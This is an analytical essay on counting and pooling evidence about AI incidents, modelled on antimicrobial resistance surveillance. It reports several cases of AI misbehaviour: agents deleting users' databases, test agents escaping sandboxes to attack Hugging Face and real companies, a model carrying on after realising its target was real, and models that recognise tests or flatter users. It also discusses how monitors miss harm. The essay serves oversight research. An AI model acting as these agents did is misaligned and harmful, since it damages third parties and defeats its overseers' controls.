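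The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated the same kind of work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles, and a language model sorts them into *incidents*, where harm has happened, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an incident much like the accountant's. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) describes a hazard, since nobody had reported any harm.

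Automatic sorting saves labour but makes mistakes. The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were taking part in a hacking exercise. The OECD labels such text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

Neither collection records how often people used a system without trouble. If the number of incidents doubles in a year while use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, but a graph of incidents shows only the doubling. Press interest also changes, so ten newspapers may cover the first deleted database while none cover the fiftieth.

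In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make descriptions of AI incidents more consistent. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering details such as the type of harm and the system involved. If the framework is adopted across incident databases and regulators, their records will be easier to match. It can't reveal incidents that nobody reported, or how often the systems were used.

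A narrower collection can have better raw data. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, lists court cases in which somebody relied on citations that an AI system invented. The cases come from court decisions, so readers can often check the original documents. The list grew by 35 cases in one week of 2026. But nobody knows how many court filings lawyers drafted with AI, so the growth could come from more use, more errors or more watchful judges.

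### What developers must report by law

Legal duties don't depend on press coverage, but they apply only to serious harm or risk. The main ones at the end of 2026 were:

| Law | What counts as a case | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary EU code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
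| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulator |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |

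High-risk systems include AI that employers use to choose among job applicants. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In late 2026, the European duty therefore mattered mainly for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds: access to or theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. California Assembly staff describe a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. National Law Review adds a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

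The accountant's lost database meets none of these definitions, and 10,000 similar losses wouldn't either unless together they counted as one catastrophe. A narrow definition saves the state from sorting through minor complaints, but it also means the reports can't show whether common failures are becoming more frequent.

The reports are also short. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, each one gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include logs or how many times people used the model.

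Members of the public can report too, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES explains that the largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only officials who need the information for their work may see reports about internal use.

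McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation and that the state will publish anonymised yearly totals from 2027. Outsiders therefore had no official Californian count in 2026. The EU AI Office does not appear to have published a count either.

The best-known official number comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 under consumer protection and public nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

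No court has tested these claims yet. The figure is also hard to interpret without the number of tests, since 80 losses of control would be 0.8% of 10,000 tests but only 0.0008% of 10 million. The tests took place before release, so even an exact rate would not show how often agents fail for customers.

### What developers know about use

A developer can study failures that never reach a newspaper or a regulator, because it runs the system and often stores the conversations. It also knows how many people use the system. But the conversations contain medical worries, business plans and other private matters, which neither staff nor outsiders should read freely.

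Anthropic tries to get around this with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. The model gives each group a title and description, and the tool drops groups that come from too few users.
4. The tool arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can go from "programming" to, say, "fixing errors in websites".

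Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations and found that more than 10% were about building web and mobile applications. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This suggests that it describes common uses well, but it is less suited to rare ones because it protects privacy by hiding groups below a minimum size. If the minimum were 50 users and 20 people were planning the same kind of fraud, the fraud would not appear as a separate group.

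Clio counts conversations rather than harms, so the accountant's request could appear under "organising files" whether or not the agent deleted anything. OpenAI's alignment researchers look for failures by finding conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then having AI judges check whether the model broke OpenAI's rules for its behaviour. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation.

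This method can find problems that users never report, including some that they don't notice. But "twice as likely" could mean 2% instead of 1% or 20% instead of 10%. The method also relies on AI judges, which make mistakes, and it will tend to miss failures that leave the user happy, such as a wrong tax calculation that an accountant trusts.

Developers also publish reports on misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. The total counts only networks that the company found, judged to be breaking its rules and chose to write about. It omits any that escaped notice, and better detection could raise it even if misuse fell. Other companies can use the reports to recognise the same attackers, but outsiders rarely get access to the conversations behind them.

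A *system card* is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and the results of safety tests. The developer knows how many times it ran each test, so system cards can give proper rates. But most of these rates come from artificial tasks run before release, sometimes with safeguards turned off. A model that deletes the wrong files in 1% of tests may do so more or less often in an accountant's office.

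Developers don't keep all of the raw evidence. Under an arrangement called *zero data retention*, which protects trade secrets and personal data, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, with certain exceptions. If the accountant's firm had this arrangement and kept no log of its own, nobody could reconstruct why the agent deleted the database.

Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, describes a 3 December memorandum in which the US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told an AI system to do and what it did. The memorandum does not legally require companies to keep such records, but it gives them a reason to do so.

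### Outside investigations

Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident from the public traces it leaves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

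On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the company's promise to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Some safety researchers had already criticised the idea of a voluntary framework, according to Fortune (2026). Under such a framework OpenAI still searches its own records and chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the six examples are most of what it found or a small part.

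Other investigators work with the company's permission. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three researchers investigated, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from another organisation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days at OpenAI's offices, two at first and the rest on later visits.

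The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Investigators therefore need the time and tools to interpret raw data as well as access to it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a different kind of access because it runs its own tests and keeps the records. One of its tests began on 25 July 2026, and three days later its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved a rival's model, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies as Claude Mythos 5.

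Here one investigator could compare two companies' models in the same test and count events by the same rules. The counts still don't show that Anthropic's model was more likely to break the limits. If it had 170 runs and OpenAI's had 20, for example, both would have averaged one event in ten runs. The institute had also given the models internet access on purpose, without telling them clearly how they could use it.

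In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI named its first four in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
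- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

OpenAI says the evaluators can get source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on their task. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, that OpenAI chooses the staff Apollo may interview, and that Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance.

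This access should still reveal much more than a system card does. But the evaluators will mostly study how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. None of the four projects is designed to measure how often a released agent deletes a customer's files.

### The test incidents at Irregular

The most thoroughly documented AI incidents of 2026 happened in tests, and several came from one contractor. Irregular, a security company, checks how well unreleased models can hack by giving them *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. In the spring of 2026 some models reached the real internet during these exercises and entered the systems of outside companies. The public learned of this over seven weeks, from four developers:

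| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face attack |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
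| 4 August | OpenAI discloses an incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents |

Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The incidents might have stayed hidden without the search.

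Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each named Irregular in their statements. Google's security chief referred only to a "training partner". But Irregular confirmed its role and said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google spoke publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026).

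All four developers' models had internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic and OpenAI both believed that the test environment was closed, and their models were told so in their instructions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. A model that searched for its target could find the real one and mistake it for part of the exercise.

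Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures all refer to one issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. All three involved the open internet connection, but the shared name explains only some of them.

The count depends on the unit. Irregular counts one underlying issue, while a list by developer has four entries. The developers' announcements mention eight affected organisations in total: Anthropic reports three, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each. Some of these are probably the same organisation, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real website. There could be anywhere from three to eight, and outsiders can't remove the duplicates because the developers haven't named the organisations.

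Only Anthropic published both the number of test runs it checked and the number that led to incidents. It found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says that incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but doesn't say how many it ran. That rate allows at most one incident if it ran 20,000 simulations, but up to 49 if it ran 500,000.

Neither rate applies to ordinary use. Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring that protect its released models, and says these would have blocked the behaviour.

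Irregular was in the best position to connect the incidents, since it ran the tests for all four developers. Each developer could search its own records but not the others'. OpenAI knew a little more, because Irregular had told it about related incidents at other companies. Anthropic planned to give METR all of its transcripts, but METR would see only Anthropic's part of the problem.

On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In its own account later that month, the company said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so. A contractor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to let them speak first. The Record noted that the account again gave no total and used words such as "several" and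 "a handful".

Outsiders had to piece the story together from separate announcements. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, was losing track of accidental cyberattacks, so he created a tag for them on 5 August. By then it was clear that three of the developers had used the same contractor, but nobody could have learned about Google from their statements.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, while one badly configured test is evidence about how a supplier was managed. The badly configured test explains how the models got online, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Google says its model stopped each time.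 Somebody with the transcripts from all four developers could have compared how different models behaved after the same mistake.

Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because they caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic also blamed the test set-up more than its models, but published a long report. Both decisions were probably legal in California. Nothing in the public accounts suggests deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage or a model deceiving its developer, so the incidents would not have met SB 53's definition.

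Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure when he spoke in London on 3 November. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he had still published few technical details.

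## What resistance surveillance teaches about pooling AI evidence

Nobody has an overview of AI systems in everyday use like the one Irregular had of its own tests. Developers, customers and journalists see only a selection of cases, much as hospital results cover only a selection of infections, so it is useful to check AI evidence for the errors that resistance networks have found in their own data.

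Several researchers already want to monitor AI with public health methods, mostly those used in drug safety, vaccine monitoring and epidemic tracking. Two parallels, measuring use as well as harm and joining data from different holders, come from their work. The parallels with selective culturing, breakpoints, quality assessment and coverage ratings are inferences from how resistance surveillance works. Some published findings about AI support these inferences but do not prove that the same remedies would work.

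### Counting use as well as harm

Resistance percentages and incidences both need a denominator, and outsiders who study AI often have none. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to construct one for chatbots and self-harm. The denominator was conversations in which Americans sought support about these subjects, and the question was how often the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it.

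No public source had the answer, so they combined partial ones:

1. Estimate how many Americans use chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic.
2. Assume that 0.15% of them have such a conversation each week, the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations OpenAI said showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. Apply the share of bad answers implied by OpenAI's own tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

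| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The share of chatbot conversations that were harmful fell by almost half, but the number of harmful ones rose by two-thirds, so more people got a harmful answer.

The figures are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also assumes that every rival's chatbot improved exactly as ChatGPT did. After allowing for errors of this kind, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that harm per conversation rose, and a 32% chance that the data cannot show which happened.

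Yearly totals also don't show changes within each year. The same method gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week among 34 million weekly users in January 2024, and about 29,000 among 243 million in December 2025. The increase in the yearly total therefore came from the months in between, before OpenAI's safeguards improved. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

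They also give no answer when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, much as ECDC withholds percentages based on fewer than 20 isolates. They label both cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable", partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

Better data exist for self-driving cars because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database. The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 out of a possible 1.

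The researchers then used each source to sort the months into six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the database, which makes the poor result more credible. News reports were a very poor substitute for a proper count, even though part of the mismatch probably comes from the database's small numbers, never more than four cases a month, and its inclusion of some crashes outside California.

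It is also easy to claim too much from the mileage data. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in incidents per mile was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

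### Which sessions get reviewed

A developer with millions of sessions cannot have people read them all. Staff mostly read those that users have complained about or software has flagged, just as doctors mostly take cultures from patients who look very ill. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) notes that developers commonly check a harm detector by reading the sessions it has flagged. This shows how many alarms are false, but not how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

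An invented example shows what this can do to the figures. A developer's AI agent handles one million sessions a year, and in 4,000 of them (0.4%) it does something harmful, such as deleting files it should have kept. Software sorts the sessions by how suspicious they look:

| Alarm | Sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2,000 | 800 |
| Weak | 18,000 | 720 |
| None | 980,000 | 2,480 |

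In the first year, staff review every session with an alarm. The developer then cuts the team, and in the second year staff review only the strong alarms, while the agent behaves exactly as before.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions reviewed | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful sessions found | 1,520 | 800 |
| Harmful share of reviewed sessions | 7.6% | 40% |
| True harmful share of all sessions | 0.4% | 0.4% |

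A journalist could report that the harmful share had risen fivefold, while the developer could advertise a 47% fall in cases. The Thai hospital's figures for resistant *E. coli* diverged in the same way when researchers deleted cultures from its records.

The easiest remedy is to publish the review rate, as ECDC publishes the blood culture rate. Readers would then see that the review rate here fell from 20 to 2 per 1,000 sessions, and would know not to compare the two years. The developer already has both numbers, so publishing them would take almost no work, but it wouldn't correct the figures.

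A random sample does. Suppose that in the second year staff also read 10,000 sessions chosen at random from the 998,000 without a strong alarm. They should find about 32 harmful ones:

- Harmful sessions without a strong alarm: 32 / 10,000 × 998,000 = about 3,200
- All harmful sessions: 3,200 + 800 = 4,000

The 95% range due to chance would be roughly 3,000 to 5,300. Staff would read 12,000 sessions in all, fewer than in the first year, and get a much better estimate. With a random sample of only 1,000, they would expect about three harmful sessions, and the range would widen to roughly 1,400 to 9,500.

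A developer that has kept its logs can correct its figures by reviewing last year's sessions, but a hospital cannot go back and take blood from last year's untested patients. The review needs staff time, permission to read ordinary users' sessions, and logs that show whether harm occurred.

Random samples usually miss rare events. If a failure happens once in a million sessions, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, so developers still need to review flagged sessions. EU monitoring of resistance in farm animals combines random samples with selective culture plates for the same reason.

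Data from Anthropic suggest that selection matters in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. To track trends over time, they used conversations on which users had given feedback. The share of these with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they warn that the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed, so the rise may not reflect a change in the model.

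Users also gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that looked for problems only where users complained or their mood got worse would tend to miss this kind of harm.

### Where harm begins

Two developers with the same failures will report different numbers if they define an incident differently. Suppose each has 100 sessions in which an agent deleted files without permission. In 70, the user restored everything from a backup, in 20 the user lost a few hours' work, and in 10 the files were permanently lost. One developer counts only permanent losses and reports 10 incidents, while the other counts every unauthorised deletion and reports 100.

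The problem already affects public data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's standards institute, NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It finds no trusted standards for monitoring and cites research showing that each incident database uses its own criteria.

Resistance networks can apply a new breakpoint to old results if laboratories have kept the MIC. The equivalent for AI would be to record the facts behind each verdict: what the agent did, whether it had permission, whether the user could undo the action, and how much money or time was lost. An analyst could then apply either developer's definition, or a new one, to both sets of records. A label such as "serious", like the letter R, can't be reclassified under a new definition without the underlying data, and the record should at least include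 the edition of the definition used to assign it.

Severity is harder to record than an MIC, which is measured in milligrams per litre, because no single unit covers both a leaked medical record and a deleted database. Converting both to money would hide the judgement involved, so recording several plain facts about each incident is more useful than giving it one score.

AI monitoring could also use two limits for different purposes, like the clinical breakpoint and the epidemiological cut-off. A regulator could ask firms to report serious harm promptly and to submit a simple count of sessions in which an agent exceeded its permissions, whether or not this caused harm. The count would include cases like Google's test incidents. Abraham and colleagues recommend legal protection for firms that report such near misses.

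Keeping the original log is better still, because analysts can search it later, as researchers searched stored bacteria for *mcr-1*. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) argues for standard records of individual outputs, because totals can show that a system has drifted but individual records can reveal early signs of harm. But *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends deleting even a detector's results once monitoring no longer requires them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample of logs for longer, with personal details removed, and only basic facts from the rest. Analysts could then use the sample to estimate how common a newly discovered failure had been, unless it was very rare.

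### Testing the monitors

Even with one definition and random samples, two developers' monitors may judge the same session differently. To check for this, an independent body could adapt the EARS-Net exercise by sending every developer the same sessions, for which it already knows the correct answers, and scoring the results. Developers would use their normal mix of software and human reviewers, and the body would count missed harms and false alarms separately.

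Suppose two developers have identical agents that cause harm in 0.4% of sessions, and each runs its own monitor on a large random sample of sessions. The first monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The second detects 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

- Measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate
- First developer: 0.004 × 0.90 + 0.996 × 0.01 = 1.36%
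- Second developer: 0.004 × 0.60 + 0.996 × 0.001 = 0.34%

The first developer appears to have four times as much harm, although its monitor is the better one at finding it. The shared test would reveal both error rates, and an analyst could then correct the figures:

- True share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives 0.4% for both. When harm is rare, a small error in the measured false alarm rate can change the corrected figure a lot. If the first monitor's false alarm rate were 1.2% instead of the 1% found in the test, the corrected figure would be about 0.6%. The test therefore needs thousands of sessions that closely resemble real ones.

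Test conversations need not come from the developers' own users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* proposes checking detectors with artificial conversations and real ones from outside sources, so that staff don't have to read private sessions routinely. In medicine, Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed a way to re-check AI devices periodically without hospitals seeing the manufacturer's code or the manufacturer seeing patient data. Both proposals address the kind of secrecy that would complicate a shared test for rival developers, though neither is such a test.

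Agreeing on the right answers is harder. A reference laboratory can measure an MIC again, but whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" self-harm is a judgement. Mengesha and colleagues compared an AI judge with a panel of people on two such questions. The AI's answers fell within the range of the people's, but the test was too small to show that the AI was as good. An organiser would need several experts to judge each session, and should leave out, or score more leniently, any session on which they disagree. It would also have to keep the sessions secret and replace most of them every year so that developers could not tune their monitors to the test.

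### What the pool leaves out

A pool of AI evidence could publish a statement like ECDC's coverage ratings, showing:

- which developers and products send data
- which languages the monitors can handle, and how well
- what share of use falls under zero data retention
- how much use goes through models that people run on their own computers

The last item is the hardest because when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run this *open-weight* model without sending anything back. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that a cloud company that hosts the model still processes the data, but that data from many small private hosts would be difficult to collect.

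Estimates of this hidden use depend on indirect signs. Abraham and colleagues counted the people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and gave older bookmarks less weight. Bookmarks may show when interest grew, but the count can include people who never use the tools and miss people who use them every day.

Estimating a total from the monitored part assumes that the unmonitored part is similar, as it does for Romania's hospitals. That assumption is probably wrong for self-hosted models, because people who want to avoid safeguards have a reason to choose them. A pool should therefore publish its count for the monitored systems and leave the others blank, instead of dividing that count by coverage.

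The chatbot estimate already depends on this kind of scaling. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to all chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% during the two years. They note that most well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who often use companion apps such as Character.AI. These apps have fewer users than ChatGPT, but their designers make them agreeable and engaging, so ChatGPT's rate of bad answers may be a poor guide to theirs.

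Language gaps can be just as misleading. Incident databases contain mostly dramatic events reported in English. If a monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions in English and 30% in Bengali, an equally harmful Bengali version of a product will look three times as safe.

### Joining what developers, customers and the public know

Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. None of them alone could say how often AI agents delete customers' databases and what the losses cost.

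Stein and colleagues call their solution "interconnected" monitoring. They want governments to link three kinds of data: where firms have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. If several employers screen job applicants with one model, for example, complaints of discrimination at one of them would be a reason to check the others. Some of the data they suggest requesting, with the drawbacks they list, are:

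| Data | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use in each industry | Find industries that depend heavily on AI | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy | Decide which uses to regulate first | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Chat logs from users who consent | Study failures of safeguards | Users who consent may not be typical |
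| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

Experience with human and animal data suggests that figures from such sources should not simply be added together. A developer counts sessions, a customer counts failed jobs, and a public database counts events, so the deletion of the accountant's database could be counted three times. The data holders would need shared definitions, and each record would need the model version, the date and a common case number. Until then, it is safer to report the figures side by side, as EFSA and ECDC do.

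The public could contribute more than news stories. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a problem, as Americans can report suspected side effects of vaccines. The organiser would look for patterns across reports and plan in advance how to respond to them. A hospital that collected doctors' complaints about an AI note-taker might discover that the tool often gets medication schedules wrong.

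Reports of this kind can reveal failures that no monitor was designed to find, but not how common those failures are, because most people with a problem never report it and the organiser may not know how many people used the system. They would be far more informative if combined with the developer's usage data.

Some harms never appear in a log, such as a user's growing loneliness over a year. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that health studies should routinely measure people's use of AI, as they already do with diet and exercise. Researchers could then compare the later health of heavy and light users. But lonely people may use chatbots more, so a difference would not prove that chatbots caused it.

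Stein and colleagues favour having governments combine the data, since they can compel companies to report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) instead proposes an international monitoring body that would start with public sources, so that it could begin work before new laws exist. National AI safety institutes would connect it to closed data. The mismatch between news reports and Californian collision records suggests that a body without closed data would have little idea how common most failures are.

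### Where the comparison breaks down

Some AI models can recognise a test, which bacteria cannot do. Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in real use. A good score before release is therefore weaker evidence than a good score on an external quality assessment. Monitoring real sessions reduces the problem, though a model might also behave differently if it could tell which sessions people review. AI judges could recognise a shared test set too. To prevent this, the organiser could hide test sessions among ordinary ones, which is much easier with text than with bacteria in a hospital.

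AI systems also change far faster than surveillance reports appear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. EARS-Net takes about 20 months to publish a result, and even a yearly average published immediately would have hidden the episode. If 5% of sessions were harmful that week and 0.4% were harmful in the other 51 weeks, the average for the year would be 0.5%.

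Each record therefore needs the exact model version, and the figures have to come out weekly or even daily. A large developer has enough sessions to report that often, whereas a small country with ten resistant infections a quarter has too few cases. But weekly reporting leaves less time to check the figures, and a shared test of the monitors may be out of date by the time its results arrive.

Angry social media posts were enough to draw attention to the GPT-4o fault, but Dai and colleagues argue that this fault was widespread and easy to turn into a funny or shocking post. A fault that affects a few hundred people with a rare illness would probably not spread online in the same way, so a network may still be needed to detect it.

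The companies that hold AI data also sell the products. A hospital has little to gain from hiding resistant *E. coli*, but a developer may lose customers if it reports more harm than its rivals. In the invented example, a regulator that rewarded low case counts would have rewarded the developer for cutting its review team. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on drug safety and recommends that regulators run the reporting system themselves, because a company that deploys AI may have reason to work against its monitors. Published review rates and a shared test would make weak monitoring easier to spot. An outside auditor who drew the random sample would be a stronger safeguard. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026 might be able to draw that sample, but their published tasks don't include it.

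Privacy is a harder obstacle. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that privacy law and contracts with business customers can prevent developers from sharing logs. Removing names is not always enough. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that even summaries of many conversations can leak identifying details, such as an email address next to a question about anxiety medication.

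Developers could avoid much of this by sharing only counts, as most countries do with GLASS. *CanaryBench* suggests also considering *differential privacy*, which adds small random errors to published statistics to hide whether a particular person is included. An error of three barely matters in a count of 4,000, but it makes a count of two useless. Counts also share a drawback of GLASS totals, because an analyst cannot later work out from them which failures occurred together. An investigator would still need access to the logs on the developer's premises to study rare and complicated cases.

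AI is in one respect much easier to monitor than resistance, because a few companies hold most chatbot logs and their computers can record every session automatically. EARS-Net needs results from about 2,000 laboratories, and many infected patients are never tested. The AI companies could count nearly all use and estimate the more common harms well from random samples, without thousands of new laboratories or a statistical model to fill in missing countries.

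The same concentration of users makes a pooled count vulnerable to one contributor's missing data. Missing data from France, which has 15% of the EU's population, distorted the European figures for 2023. OpenAI had around 60% of chatbot users at the end of 2025, so leaving out its data could distort a pooled AI count even more.
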